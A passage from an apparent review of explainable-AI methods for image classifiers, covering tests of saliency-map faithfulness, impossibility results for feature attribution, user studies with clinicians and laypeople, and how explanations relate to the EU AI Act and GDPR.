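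A map can therefore get a better result just by being blurry. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses nothing except the map. Yet a slight blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. ROAD is a variant designed to stop the shape of the removed region from revealing the class. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing helped one method.

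Before any blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside the ROAR result rather than abandoning ROAR.

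*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes another problem. The developers of ROAD found that the ranking of the methods can depend on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first.

### Pictures with a known answer

In an artificial task, the researcher decides which features of a picture determine its label. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, built three sets of pictures with simple shapes on textured backgrounds. They computed each label with a fixed formula from visual properties such as how often a shape appears, so the formula also determines how much each shape should count. The background was a regular pattern of lines in the first set, a single wood texture in the second, and one of 5,640 textures in the third. The researchers trained a convolutional network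 on each set to nearly perfect accuracy, then compared the maps from 13 explanation methods with the correct maps derived from the formula.

One of their measures is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving its values around. On this measure, where 0 is a perfect match, guided backpropagation averaged 0.019 to 0.035, Grad-CAM 0.225 to 0.313, and RISE 0.302 to 0.913. RISE had its best result on the third set. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that a network that had seen thousands of backgrounds had learned to ignore them, so covering parts of the picture confused it less. If so, the poor results of methods that cover parts of the image are partly due to the damage this does to the image. The researchers used default settings throughout, although they acknowledge that these methods need extensive tuning.

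Guided backpropagation does surprisingly well, given that its maps barely depend on the weights. This is possibly because the pictures contain few objects besides the shapes, and all the shapes matter, so a method that shows what is there, but not what the network uses, could get close to the right answer. The result would be more convincing if the pictures had included conspicuous shapes that didn't affect the label. On a second measure, which is more sensitive to noise, guided backpropagation came seventh on the first set.

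The formula correctly explains the label, but the network may predict the label in a different way. High accuracy makes it likely that the network uses the shapes, but it may respond only to their outlines, while the correct map covers their whole area. The problem is worse if two features predict the label equally well. If a marker appeared on every X-ray with opacity and on no others, a perfectly accurate network could use either the opacity or the marker.

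The 2022 study that planted hospital tags in X-rays had a better safeguard. It added the tag to new images and tested whether the network's output changed. Newer datasets extend the idea to concepts. For example, the artificial pictures of Schmalwasser and colleagues let researchers check whether a value called "striped" measured stripes.

### When tests and methods disagree

The three kinds of test do not single out a best method:

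| Method | When the weights become random | Removal with retraining | Rank among 13 on the three artificial sets, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | No better than chance | 4, 5, 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | No better than chance | 1, 1 (tied), 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | No better than chance | 3, 4, 3 |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Among the best on CIFAR-10 | 6, 7, 7 |
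| LRP | Map changes less than for gradient methods | Not in these studies | 2, 1 (tied), 2 |

Some of the disagreement may arise because these results come from different networks and images. But the tests also measure different things. Grad-CAM's coarse maps help it in ROAR but hurt it when the correct answer is a small shape.

The maps also often disagree with one another. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which different algorithms gave widely different explanations of the same decision. This is a problem for anyone who has to give an applicant a single explanation, and it lets a company choose a harmless one.

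Two maps can disagree and both be correct, as when the toy network's marker had a share of 75% relative to a blank image and 0% relative to a healthy patient's X-ray from the same hospital. So the analyst should first check whether the maps use the same baseline and explain the same output. If they do, the analyst should test an edit to the image for which the maps predict different results. In the example with two markers, occlusion gives each marker 0 and Shapley values give each 0.5. Removing both markers lowers the score by a full point, which fits the Shapley values and contradicts reading the occlusion map to mean that the markers don't matter. Taking a vote among the methods would be much less reliable, because several of them use the same gradient and can be wrong in the same way.

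### What an attribution cannot tell anyone

Readers can draw wrong conclusions even from a perfectly calculated map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity means that in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get by itself. The paper proves that for some common questions, such as whether a slight increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, a user who relies only on these shares can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

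Three small functions show the reason. Let $x$ be the amount of lung opacity, with a baseline of 0:

$$f_1(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x),\qquad f_2(x)=\frac{x}{2},\qquad f_3(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1.5)$$

For a patient with $x=2$, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ all output 1, and all output 0 at the baseline. With only one feature, completeness forces its share to be 1 in every case. But a little more opacity would leave $f_1$ unchanged, raise $f_2$ and lower $f_3$. The share can't show this difference, but running the model once more at $x=2.1$ can, since the outputs are then 1, 1.05 and 0.9.

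The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models don't. "Guessing" also refers to the worst case, because the user's rule has to work for every model in the class. The rule might work better on a real network, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, some of which contained images.

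For image networks, this rules out two common inferences: that a positive share means more of the feature would raise the score, and that a share of zero means the network would ignore a change. The shares still correctly divide the score's difference from the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which is not complete, but that is no evidence that Grad-CAM predicts the effect of changes any better. The plain gradient does predict the effect of very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs. One of their examples is testing whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray, which is essentially the marker problem.

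Günther and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether an explanation gives the recipient any information about the model beyond the prediction itself. They consider all the models that the recipient thinks possible, and count an explanation as informative if learning it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function could have that gradient at one point and do anything elsewhere. It becomes informative if the recipient knows that the gradient is limited in size and can't change quickly from point to point. SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The negative results still hold if the recipient gets any finite number of these explanations.

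Some explanations are informative even for complex models. The closest counterfactual is informative because every input nearer to the original must get the original answer. A rule that holds without exception for a whole region of inputs is also informative. But practical search programs rarely guarantee that they have found the closest counterfactual, and for an image it would probably differ from the original by a change too small to see. An explanation can therefore be informative in this sense and still be of no use to a patient.

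The proofs cover data in tables, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work. Like a tree of limited depth, a network with a fixed number of weights can't fit arbitrarily many points, so the negative results may not carry over directly. With millions of weights, however, this restriction could be too weak to help. In practice, an explanation should probably come with evidence of how stable it is, such as the results for slightly different versions of the image.

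*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. Suppose markers and opacity almost always occur together. One training run might produce a network that relies mainly on the marker, and another run an equally accurate network that relies mainly on the opacity. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to differ between them. The paper's detailed calculations are for other kinds of model, but its core proof requires only that such rival models exist. An explanation of last year's network therefore may not be true of this year's retrained version, even if the two are equally accurate.

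### Auditing concept explanations

Explanations in terms of concepts need checking too, since a plausible name can hide a bad measurement. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, propose an audit that works rather like LIME, except that its second model predicts how the value of a concept such as "lesion" responds to changes in the image. The audit rates the concept on five measures:

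- whether the regions that affect it are the right ones
- how well the second model imitates its responses
- whether the regions that supposedly matter really change it
- whether it stays stable under small disturbances
- whether repeated audits agree

Mollapour and colleagues tried this on photographs of the retina. They compared concepts from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a vision-language model. MedSAM was better at locating the concepts, and the second model explained 85% of the variation in its responses. The vision-language model did better on the third measure for blood vessels, and its values were more stable under some kinds of image artefact. A single overall grade would have hidden the fact that neither source was better throughout.

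The 85% measures how well one model imitates a concept's responses, not whether a diagnosis depends on the concept. A lesion detector could pass all five checks even if the network that makes the diagnosis doesn't use lesions. To test whether the diagnosis depends on the concept, the analyst has to change the concept inside the network or in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. An audit of concept explanations needs both the imitation measure and this test, along with the check of the concept images that Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest, which assesses whether a concept direction is likely to transfer to the task images.

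### A minimum set of checks

An analyst with full access to the network can run the following checks in a reasonable time. An outsider who can only query the network cannot run the first.

1. Randomise all the weights and redraw some maps, keeping the signs. If they barely change, use another method. This is necessary only once for each method and network design.
2. Run a deletion test on a few hundred images, with at least two fillings. Compare the map with a random order, an edge filter and random blocks about as large and compact as the regions it highlights. The blocks matter because of the advantage that blurry maps have.
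3. Repeat the explanation with another reasonable baseline, other random numbers if the method uses any, and slightly shifted images. Report whatever changes.
4. For the decision in question, change the feature that the explanation names and leave the rest of the image alone. Then make equally large changes elsewhere, and compare the effects on the score.

The last check takes precedence over the others because it concerns the actual decision. If changing the named feature has no more effect than the comparison changes, the analyst should not report the explanation, even if the method did well in the first three checks. Before rejecting the explanation, the analyst should rule out duplicated evidence by changing all copies of the feature together. Suppose a map of the toy X-ray highlighted the bottom right quarter, and the draft explanation named the lung opacity there as the main reason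 for the diagnosis. Covering that quarter lowers the score by 0.5, and covering both opacity quarters lowers it by 1. Covering the corner with the marker lowers it by 3, so the draft is wrong and the patient should not receive it.

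## Whether explanations help people understand a network

An explanation can be true of the network and still not help the person reading it. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people a task that involves the network and comparing those who see the explanation with those who don't. In these experiments, attribution maps have helped people notice that a network relies on the background of a picture. They have been much less useful for judging whether a particular decision is right, and have sometimes made people more willing to accept a wrong one.

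### What to measure

Researchers mainly use three tasks:

- Participants study some of the network's decisions with explanations, then predict its output for new images.
- Participants see a decision with its explanation and judge whether the decision is right.
- Participants make the decision themselves with the network's help. The comparison group should see the network's answer without an explanation, because otherwise the benefit of the answer gets mixed up with the benefit of the explanation.

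The first task comes closest to measuring understanding. Someone who understands the toy network can predict that a healthy patient with a marker will get a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. In the other two tasks, a radiologist can do well just by looking at the lungs.

Results from the second and third tasks also depend on how often the network is right. Suppose doctors accept 80% of a network's correct answers to a yes-or-no question and 40% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 60%. If the network is right 80% of the time, the doctors' accuracy rises from 76% to 80%. At a new hospital where the network is right only half the time, the same explanation lowers their accuracy from 70% to 65%. A study should therefore report results separately for the network's right and wrong answers.

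People's own judgments of whether an explanation is clear are easier to collect, but they are a poor guide to whether it helped. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies with 950 online participants in total. On average, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating once they learned how they had done on the task. They also said they would choose a network without explanations over one with them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, although the explanations had often helped them very little.

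### Judging single decisions

In one of these studies, participants saw photographs of birds with Grad-CAM maps for the network's answers. The researchers left out the names of the species so that participants had to rely on the maps. Participants believed 72.4% of the right answers, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones.

In another study, participants saw four possible answers for each photograph, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's own answer was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 25%, so the maps were little help in the cases where someone checking the network would need them.

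In *HIVE*, people believed many wrong decisions that came with explanations. People often cite the study as evidence that explanations increase trust in wrong decisions, but it had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Participants also did not do well with inherently interpretable models that compare parts of an image with learned examples. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid some of the information these models use, but this objection doesn't affect *HIVE*'s Grad-CAM results.

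Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a network's labels were right, and included a group that saw no explanations. Everyone saw the image, the label, the network's confidence, a definition of the class and three typical photographs of it. Most groups also saw either an attribution map or the three training images of that class that the network represented most similarly to the test image. The network had classified a third of the test images correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial examples.

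| Additional help | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map (the pixels that best preserve the score) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

A map that had nothing to do with the network was about as useful as Grad-CAM. This suggests that participants used the maps to find the object, not to understand the decision. The similar images worked better for everyday objects, where people could see that the predicted class looked different. They can't do this with dog breeds they don't know. On the adversarial dog pictures, which the network always got wrong, people who saw any explanation tended to agree with the wrong label more often than people who saw only the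 network's confidence. This is better evidence of over-reliance than the *HIVE* result.

The mix of images makes the maps look worse than they would in ordinary use. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how common they are, accuracy on ImageNet was 84.8% without a map and up to 88.8% with one. For dog breeds, showing similar images had been harmful, but with this change it was slightly better than leaving the decision to the network alone (82.9% compared with 81.1%). Someone choosing an explanation for a product should therefore test it on images like those the product will process, and then separately on images the product gets wrong.

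### Predicting what the network will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used the prediction task with 1,150 participants. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. The participant then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters, because a map might give the answer away. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training images is

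$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\text{share of correct predictions after training with maps}}{\text{share of correct predictions after training without maps}}$$

One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without them, so the utility was 1.34. A second network sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. A third confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images were ones it had misclassified. The table gives the utility over all three sessions. Bold marks results significantly better than those with no map.

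| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The last row rules out the possibility that any coloured map, whatever it shows, helps simply by making people pay attention. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that a network looked at a fox's ears doesn't help much if both species have ears and the network responds to their shape. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but the study had only three tasks, which also differed in other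 ways.

They also found that methods that did well in deletion tests were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. A developer therefore still needs to test a map with people, even if it did well in the technical tests. The finding doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, since deletion tests have faults of their own and a simple, coarse map may teach people a rule more easily than a detailed one.

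### Agreement with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with experts' markings, but did not test whether the maps helped anyone. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how well people agree. The researchers then checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside the first group's outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

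This is useful to know if a hospital wants to use the maps to locate disease. It doesn't measure faithfulness, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge, because the error could come from either the network or the map. For example, the network was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes (AUC 0.969), but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the map was wrong, or the network recognised something that accompanies the devices.

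Agreement between a map and an expert can be just as misleading. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* warns that a map that merely traces edges can make a network appear to have medical knowledge, because dermatologists look for signs of melanoma at the border of a mole.

### Concepts instead of regions

Explanations that name concepts should do better than maps if the trouble with maps is that they don't show what the network detected. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 342 people who had to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right about eight of every ten pictures. It listed which of six features, such as a striped chest, it had detected. One group could also correct the list and see how the model's answer changed.

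| Help | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| The model's answer | 79% |
| Answer and list of features | 82% |
| Answer and list that people could correct | 83% |

Only the two groups that saw features did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer. About a third of those who could correct the list never did. The rest of that group had an accuracy of 86%, and their advantage over people who saw only the answer was significant, but only just. People who bother to make corrections may also be more careful anyway. In a parallel study with fraudulent emails, where features such as "time pressure" are a matter of opinion, correcting the list brought no improvement. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to see and people actually use them.

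The sparrow model is inherently interpretable, so correcting a feature shows its real effect on the answer. A post hoc concept explanation is not guaranteed to show that effect, and people may not notice what it does reveal. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept explanation indicated that the network had used the background. *ConEx* (2026) presents a new post hoc method and a study in which 58 people matched and named highlighted concepts. The study shows that people can recognise the concepts, but it did not test whether they can predict what the network will do.

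### Clinicians

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight of the 51 to be at low risk of bias. Among studies that measured an effect directly, 25 of 33 found that clinicians could understand the explanations, 24 of 33 found that explanations increased trust, and 23 of 34 found that they improved decisions. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the network's mistakes. Two of these found a benefit, both with explanations designed for that purpose. In one of the other four, the researchers chose cases that the network had got wrong, and clinicians went along with the network in 86% of them.

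The figure for better decisions is probably too favourable. It includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the network's answer and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Most of the improvement came from the answer, and the further gain from the maps was not statistically significant. In another of the better studies, 45 emergency physicians received a network's predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. In a third, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer images, and more detailed explanations were harder for them to understand and made their diagnoses less accurate.

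*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports better results. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a network's answers and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanations, and the difference was significant. But 20 dermatologists did worse with the explanations, while 34 did better.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. The study had only three radiologists, and each read every scan first without the Grad-CAM map and then with it, so a second look might have helped even without the map.

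### Who supplies the meaning

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that explanations are unreliable for decisions about individual patients. A map highlights part of an image, and the doctor has to guess why that part mattered. A doctor who sees disease there will naturally assume that the network saw it too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* calls this the interpretability gap and gives the example of a highlighted region that contains both a real sign of melanoma and a surgeon's pen mark. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing the network thoroughly, including on data from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explanations.

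Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the argument applies mostly to images. If an explanation names a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that means. But they concede that when a map highlights a kidney, nobody can tell whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. This is a large concession for convolutional networks, which are used mostly on images. The original argument is weaker against explanations that split a map by channel and show example images for each channel.

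Cinà and colleagues also think training can reduce misreadings, which they compare to researchers' misuse of p-values, a problem that is no reason to abandon statistics. Training may stop doctors from trusting a map too much, but it can't supply information that the map lacks. In the experiment with similar images, five machine learning researchers who used Grad-CAM judged 68% of the labels correctly, no better than the laypeople, though five people are too few to prove much.

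The best reply from defenders of explanations is that developers can use both testing and explanations. Testing a pneumonia network at another hospital can show that it performs worse there, but not that markers on the X-rays are the reason. Explanations can help developers find such faults before an expensive clinical trial. Ghassemi and colleagues would not necessarily object, since they accept that explanations can be useful for studying a network's general behaviour.

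### Readers and tasks with good evidence

The best evidence for explanations is that looking at several of them helps people tell whether a network relies on something conspicuous, like snow behind a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues had already found this with a similar network in 2016. But in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people usually missed shortcuts that they didn't suspect and that were hard to see. For laypeople judging labels of everyday objects, similar training images are a better choice than a heat map. Clinicians may benefit from explanations based on the signs they already use, but a hospital shouldn't count on an ordinary heat map to reveal the network's mistakes.

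None of these experiments tested whether a patient or a rejected applicant could use an explanation to contest a decision. An organisation could test this cheaply, since Kim and colleagues paid about $70 for a study with 50 participants. It could show participants some decisions it knows to be wrong, give half the participants the explanations too, and count how many in each group object for the right reason.

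## Giving the explanation to those entitled to it

A hospital that uses the pneumonia network, an authority that supervises the hospital and a patient whose X-ray the network has analysed may all want an explanation. One document won't serve all three, because the hospital has to decide when to rely on the network, the authority has to check what the hospital and the manufacturer claim, and the patient has to decide whether to object.

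| Recipient | What they need to know | Analysis that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, such as a hospital | When staff can rely on the network | Error rates for each site and type of machine, and the results of the search for shortcuts |
| Regulator or court | Whether the claims about the network are true | Records of the provider's checks, and edited images that the regulator chooses and runs |
| Affected person | What decided their case, and whether that is a good reason | The effect of changing the named feature in their own image, in plain words |

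A short list of the circumstances in which the network fails is probably more useful to hospital staff than a heat map for every X-ray, since ordinary heat maps have rarely helped clinicians catch a network's mistakes.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) works out which properties an explanation needs under each part of the AI Act. Besides the articles on affected people (86) and deployers (13 and 14), it covers Article 11 and Annex IV, which require providers to prepare technical documentation.

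| Property of the explanation | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only features that had an influence | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Omits no feature that had an influence | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | Not required | Within reason | Required |
| Stays similar for similar inputs | Required | Required | Required |
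| Is hard to manipulate | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Is brief | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Is detailed | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Scope | One decision | Both | Whole model |

This list is their interpretation, since the Act does not contain one. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, drawing on published evaluations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one. To score a method for an article, they averaged its ratings within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), giving less weight to properties that are only preferable or partly required. They then averaged the three group scores.

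SHAP came first everywhere, with 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for the documentation. LIME got no rating above 3. Second place for Article 86 went to Anchors, a method that looks for a short if-then rule that almost guarantees the model's answer. Its score is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{4+3}{2\times5}+\frac{1+0.5\times3}{1.5\times5}+\frac{5}{5}\right)=0.68$$

The 1 in the middle term is the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider a requirement of Article 86. The perfect rating for brevity offsets it in the average, but a court is unlikely to be persuaded by a brief explanation that changes whenever someone recomputes it. The order of the methods stayed the same when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in that test, and the ratings matter at least as much. Sovrano and colleagues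 warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

The ranking is of limited use for image networks. It covers only model-agnostic methods, which work with any kind of model, so it omits Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP. Some of the ten methods make little sense for images. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the average output changes with one feature, which is informative for a patient's age but not for a single pixel. SHAP's top ratings for faithfulness apply to exact SHAP values, but with 50 superpixels an analyst has to approximate them. No criterion covers the choice of baseline.

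The criteria are more useful than the ranking. Under Article 86, an explanation of the toy X-ray that met them would be brief and would name the marker and the opacity and nothing else.

### Duties that need other measures

In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) examined a system under development for an intensive care unit. When the unit is full, a coordinator must decide which patients can move to another ward. A deep network helps by using measurements such as heart rate to predict each patient's remaining length of stay and risks of death and readmission. The data are not images, but as with the X-ray network, the network supplies a number and a clinician decides.

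The team included engineers from the company developing the system and experts on the AI Act. They concluded that explaining single predictions can help with several duties:

- managing risks, because staff may be less inclined to follow a prediction uncritically (Article 9)
- making the output interpretable (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that the hospital must make before using the system (Article 27)

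The provider also needs suitable training data, logs, cybersecurity and a quality management system, and has to show that the predictions are accurate. Explanation methods can't meet these requirements. An explanation can indicate how a prediction came about, but someone still has to judge whether the prediction is right.

The first item on the list is the least certain. Hummel and colleagues write only that the explanations could make clinicians more critical. They did not measure whether clinicians who saw the explanations rejected more wrong predictions. A hospital should measure this before it names heat maps as a safeguard in its risk assessment.

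### How legal experts reacted

SHAP tops the ranking for the AI Act, but it did not impress the lawyers in a study of the GDPR. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) invited about thirty legal experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. Participants played the legal adviser to a bank where a model had refused a customer a loan, and judged explanations from three methods: SHAP; DiCE, which lists similar applications that would have succeeded; and LORE, which gives one rule for the refusal and another for a different result.

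Most participants found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. SHAP's overview of the whole model did worst, partly because it did not cover the customer's own case. Participants were evenly split on whether SHAP values for the single decision would let the customer contest it. A small majority thought DiCE would let the customer contest it, but not that it would help the customer check whether the refusal was lawful. The answers did not appear to depend on whether the model had been right about the customer.

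Nine people are too few to show how common these opinions are. Still, if specialists in this area of law struggle with a chart of about a dozen named features, a heat map of an X-ray is unlikely to satisfy a patient. Participants wanted combined information about the model and the case, and above all they wanted text in plain language. One suggested a layered explanation, in which readers can click for more detail.

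### Explanation cards

Readers can conclude too much from an explanation even when it is in plain language. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a 32-year-old who is refused a bank loan. The bank tells her that she would have got it with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. With a complicated model, neither assumption is safe, and only the bank can check them, because she doesn't have the model.

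An explanation card therefore adds how far the explanation remains valid and what the reader may and may not conclude from it. One sample card gives the advice to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing has no influence, and that a new job might change the result. Such additions also address the limitation proved earlier, that many explanations, taken alone, reveal nothing about how a complex model treats other cases. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative once it comes with a region in which it stays valid.

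A second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to examine a prediction of heart disease. A chart of SHAP values for similar patients can rise with age even when the predicted risk falls, as it does in one of the examples, because the SHAP values of other features can also change with age. The computer therefore changes only the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and records how the predictions change. The card shows the range of these changes. If the range is wide, the doctor should not infer anything about age from the chart.

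Nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. Günther and colleagues designed them for data in tables, and a condition such as "savings above 100 Deutschmarks" has no equivalent in pixels, so a card for an image has to refer to features that someone has identified and tested. An earlier proposal, saliency cards, covers images, but the new cards are meant for readers without expertise.

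This is possible for the toy network. The marker adds 3 points and the constant takes off 2, so with this marker in the picture the score is at least 1, however clear the lungs are. Without the marker, the score reaches 0 only if the average of the opacity channel doubles from 1 to 2. A card for the patient could look like this:

> *This illustration uses an invented patient and the toy network.* A computer program examined your chest X-ray and put the probability of pneumonia at 88%. It reports pneumonia if the probability is above 50%. The main reason for the result was a metal marker that our radiographer placed in the corner of the picture. The marker is not a sign of disease. When we covered it, the probability fell to 27%. The program also reacted to a whitish area in the lungs, which can be a sign of pneumonia. When we covered only that area, the probability fell to 73%. Covering an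 empty corner changed nothing. With the marker in the picture, the program would have reported pneumonia even if your lungs had been completely clear. Without the marker, the whitish area would have had to be twice as pronounced for the program to report pneumonia. The program's result is therefore not good evidence that you have pneumonia. The 27% is not reliable either, so you cannot conclude from it that you are healthy. You can ask for a doctor to examine the X-ray without seeing the program's result.

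The card leaves out the marker's share of 75%, which would mean little without an explanation of the baseline. For a real network, the third paragraph would need evidence from many images. The hospital could paste the marker onto X-rays of healthy patients and report how often the program then found pneumonia. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act guarantees the patient such a card if a radiologist genuinely makes the decision, so the patient might receive one only if the hospital chooses to offer it.

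### When the party explaining has something to lose

A hospital has little incentive to hand out a card that exposes a fault in its own software. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as a developer looking for errors, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, the settings and any reference data, and it benefits from an explanation that leaves the customer nothing to contest.

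These choices give whoever produces the explanation a lot of latitude. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction about the same person. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the first of 12 features, while a method that uses counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. The hospital in the toy example could choose a convenient baseline and truthfully report that the marker contributed nothing. Anyone who controls a network can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

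Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial situations. They argue that an outside examiner doesn't solve the problem, because someone with enough access to check the explanations would do better to test the decisions directly. They are right about the marker, since a regulator who can run the network on X-rays with and without markers doesn't need the hospital's heat maps to tell whether markers affect its decisions.

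However, the regulator has to know that markers are worth testing, and explanations are one way to find out. The argument is therefore stronger against letting providers choose their explanations freely than against post hoc analysis by independent analysts. A regulator could also prescribe the method, baseline and settings before the network makes any decisions, so nobody can pick the most convenient explanation afterwards.

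Bordt and colleagues consider medical diagnosis cooperative "to a degree". Doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis, but their interests diverge once a wrong one has caused harm. The manufacturer's interests may differ from the start. In the intensive care example, according to the legal analysis, the company could certify its own system without an outside body.

The legal experts in the loan study were less worried. They showed no concern about a conflict of interest in their questionnaires, although some identified one when interviewed. But they were answering as the bank's adviser, and State and colleagues had assumed that the bank was honest.

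### Replacing the network with an interpretable model

The bank would have far less room to choose an explanation if the model's own computation were the explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that important decisions should use such inherently interpretable models. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

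Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows heat maps for a photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

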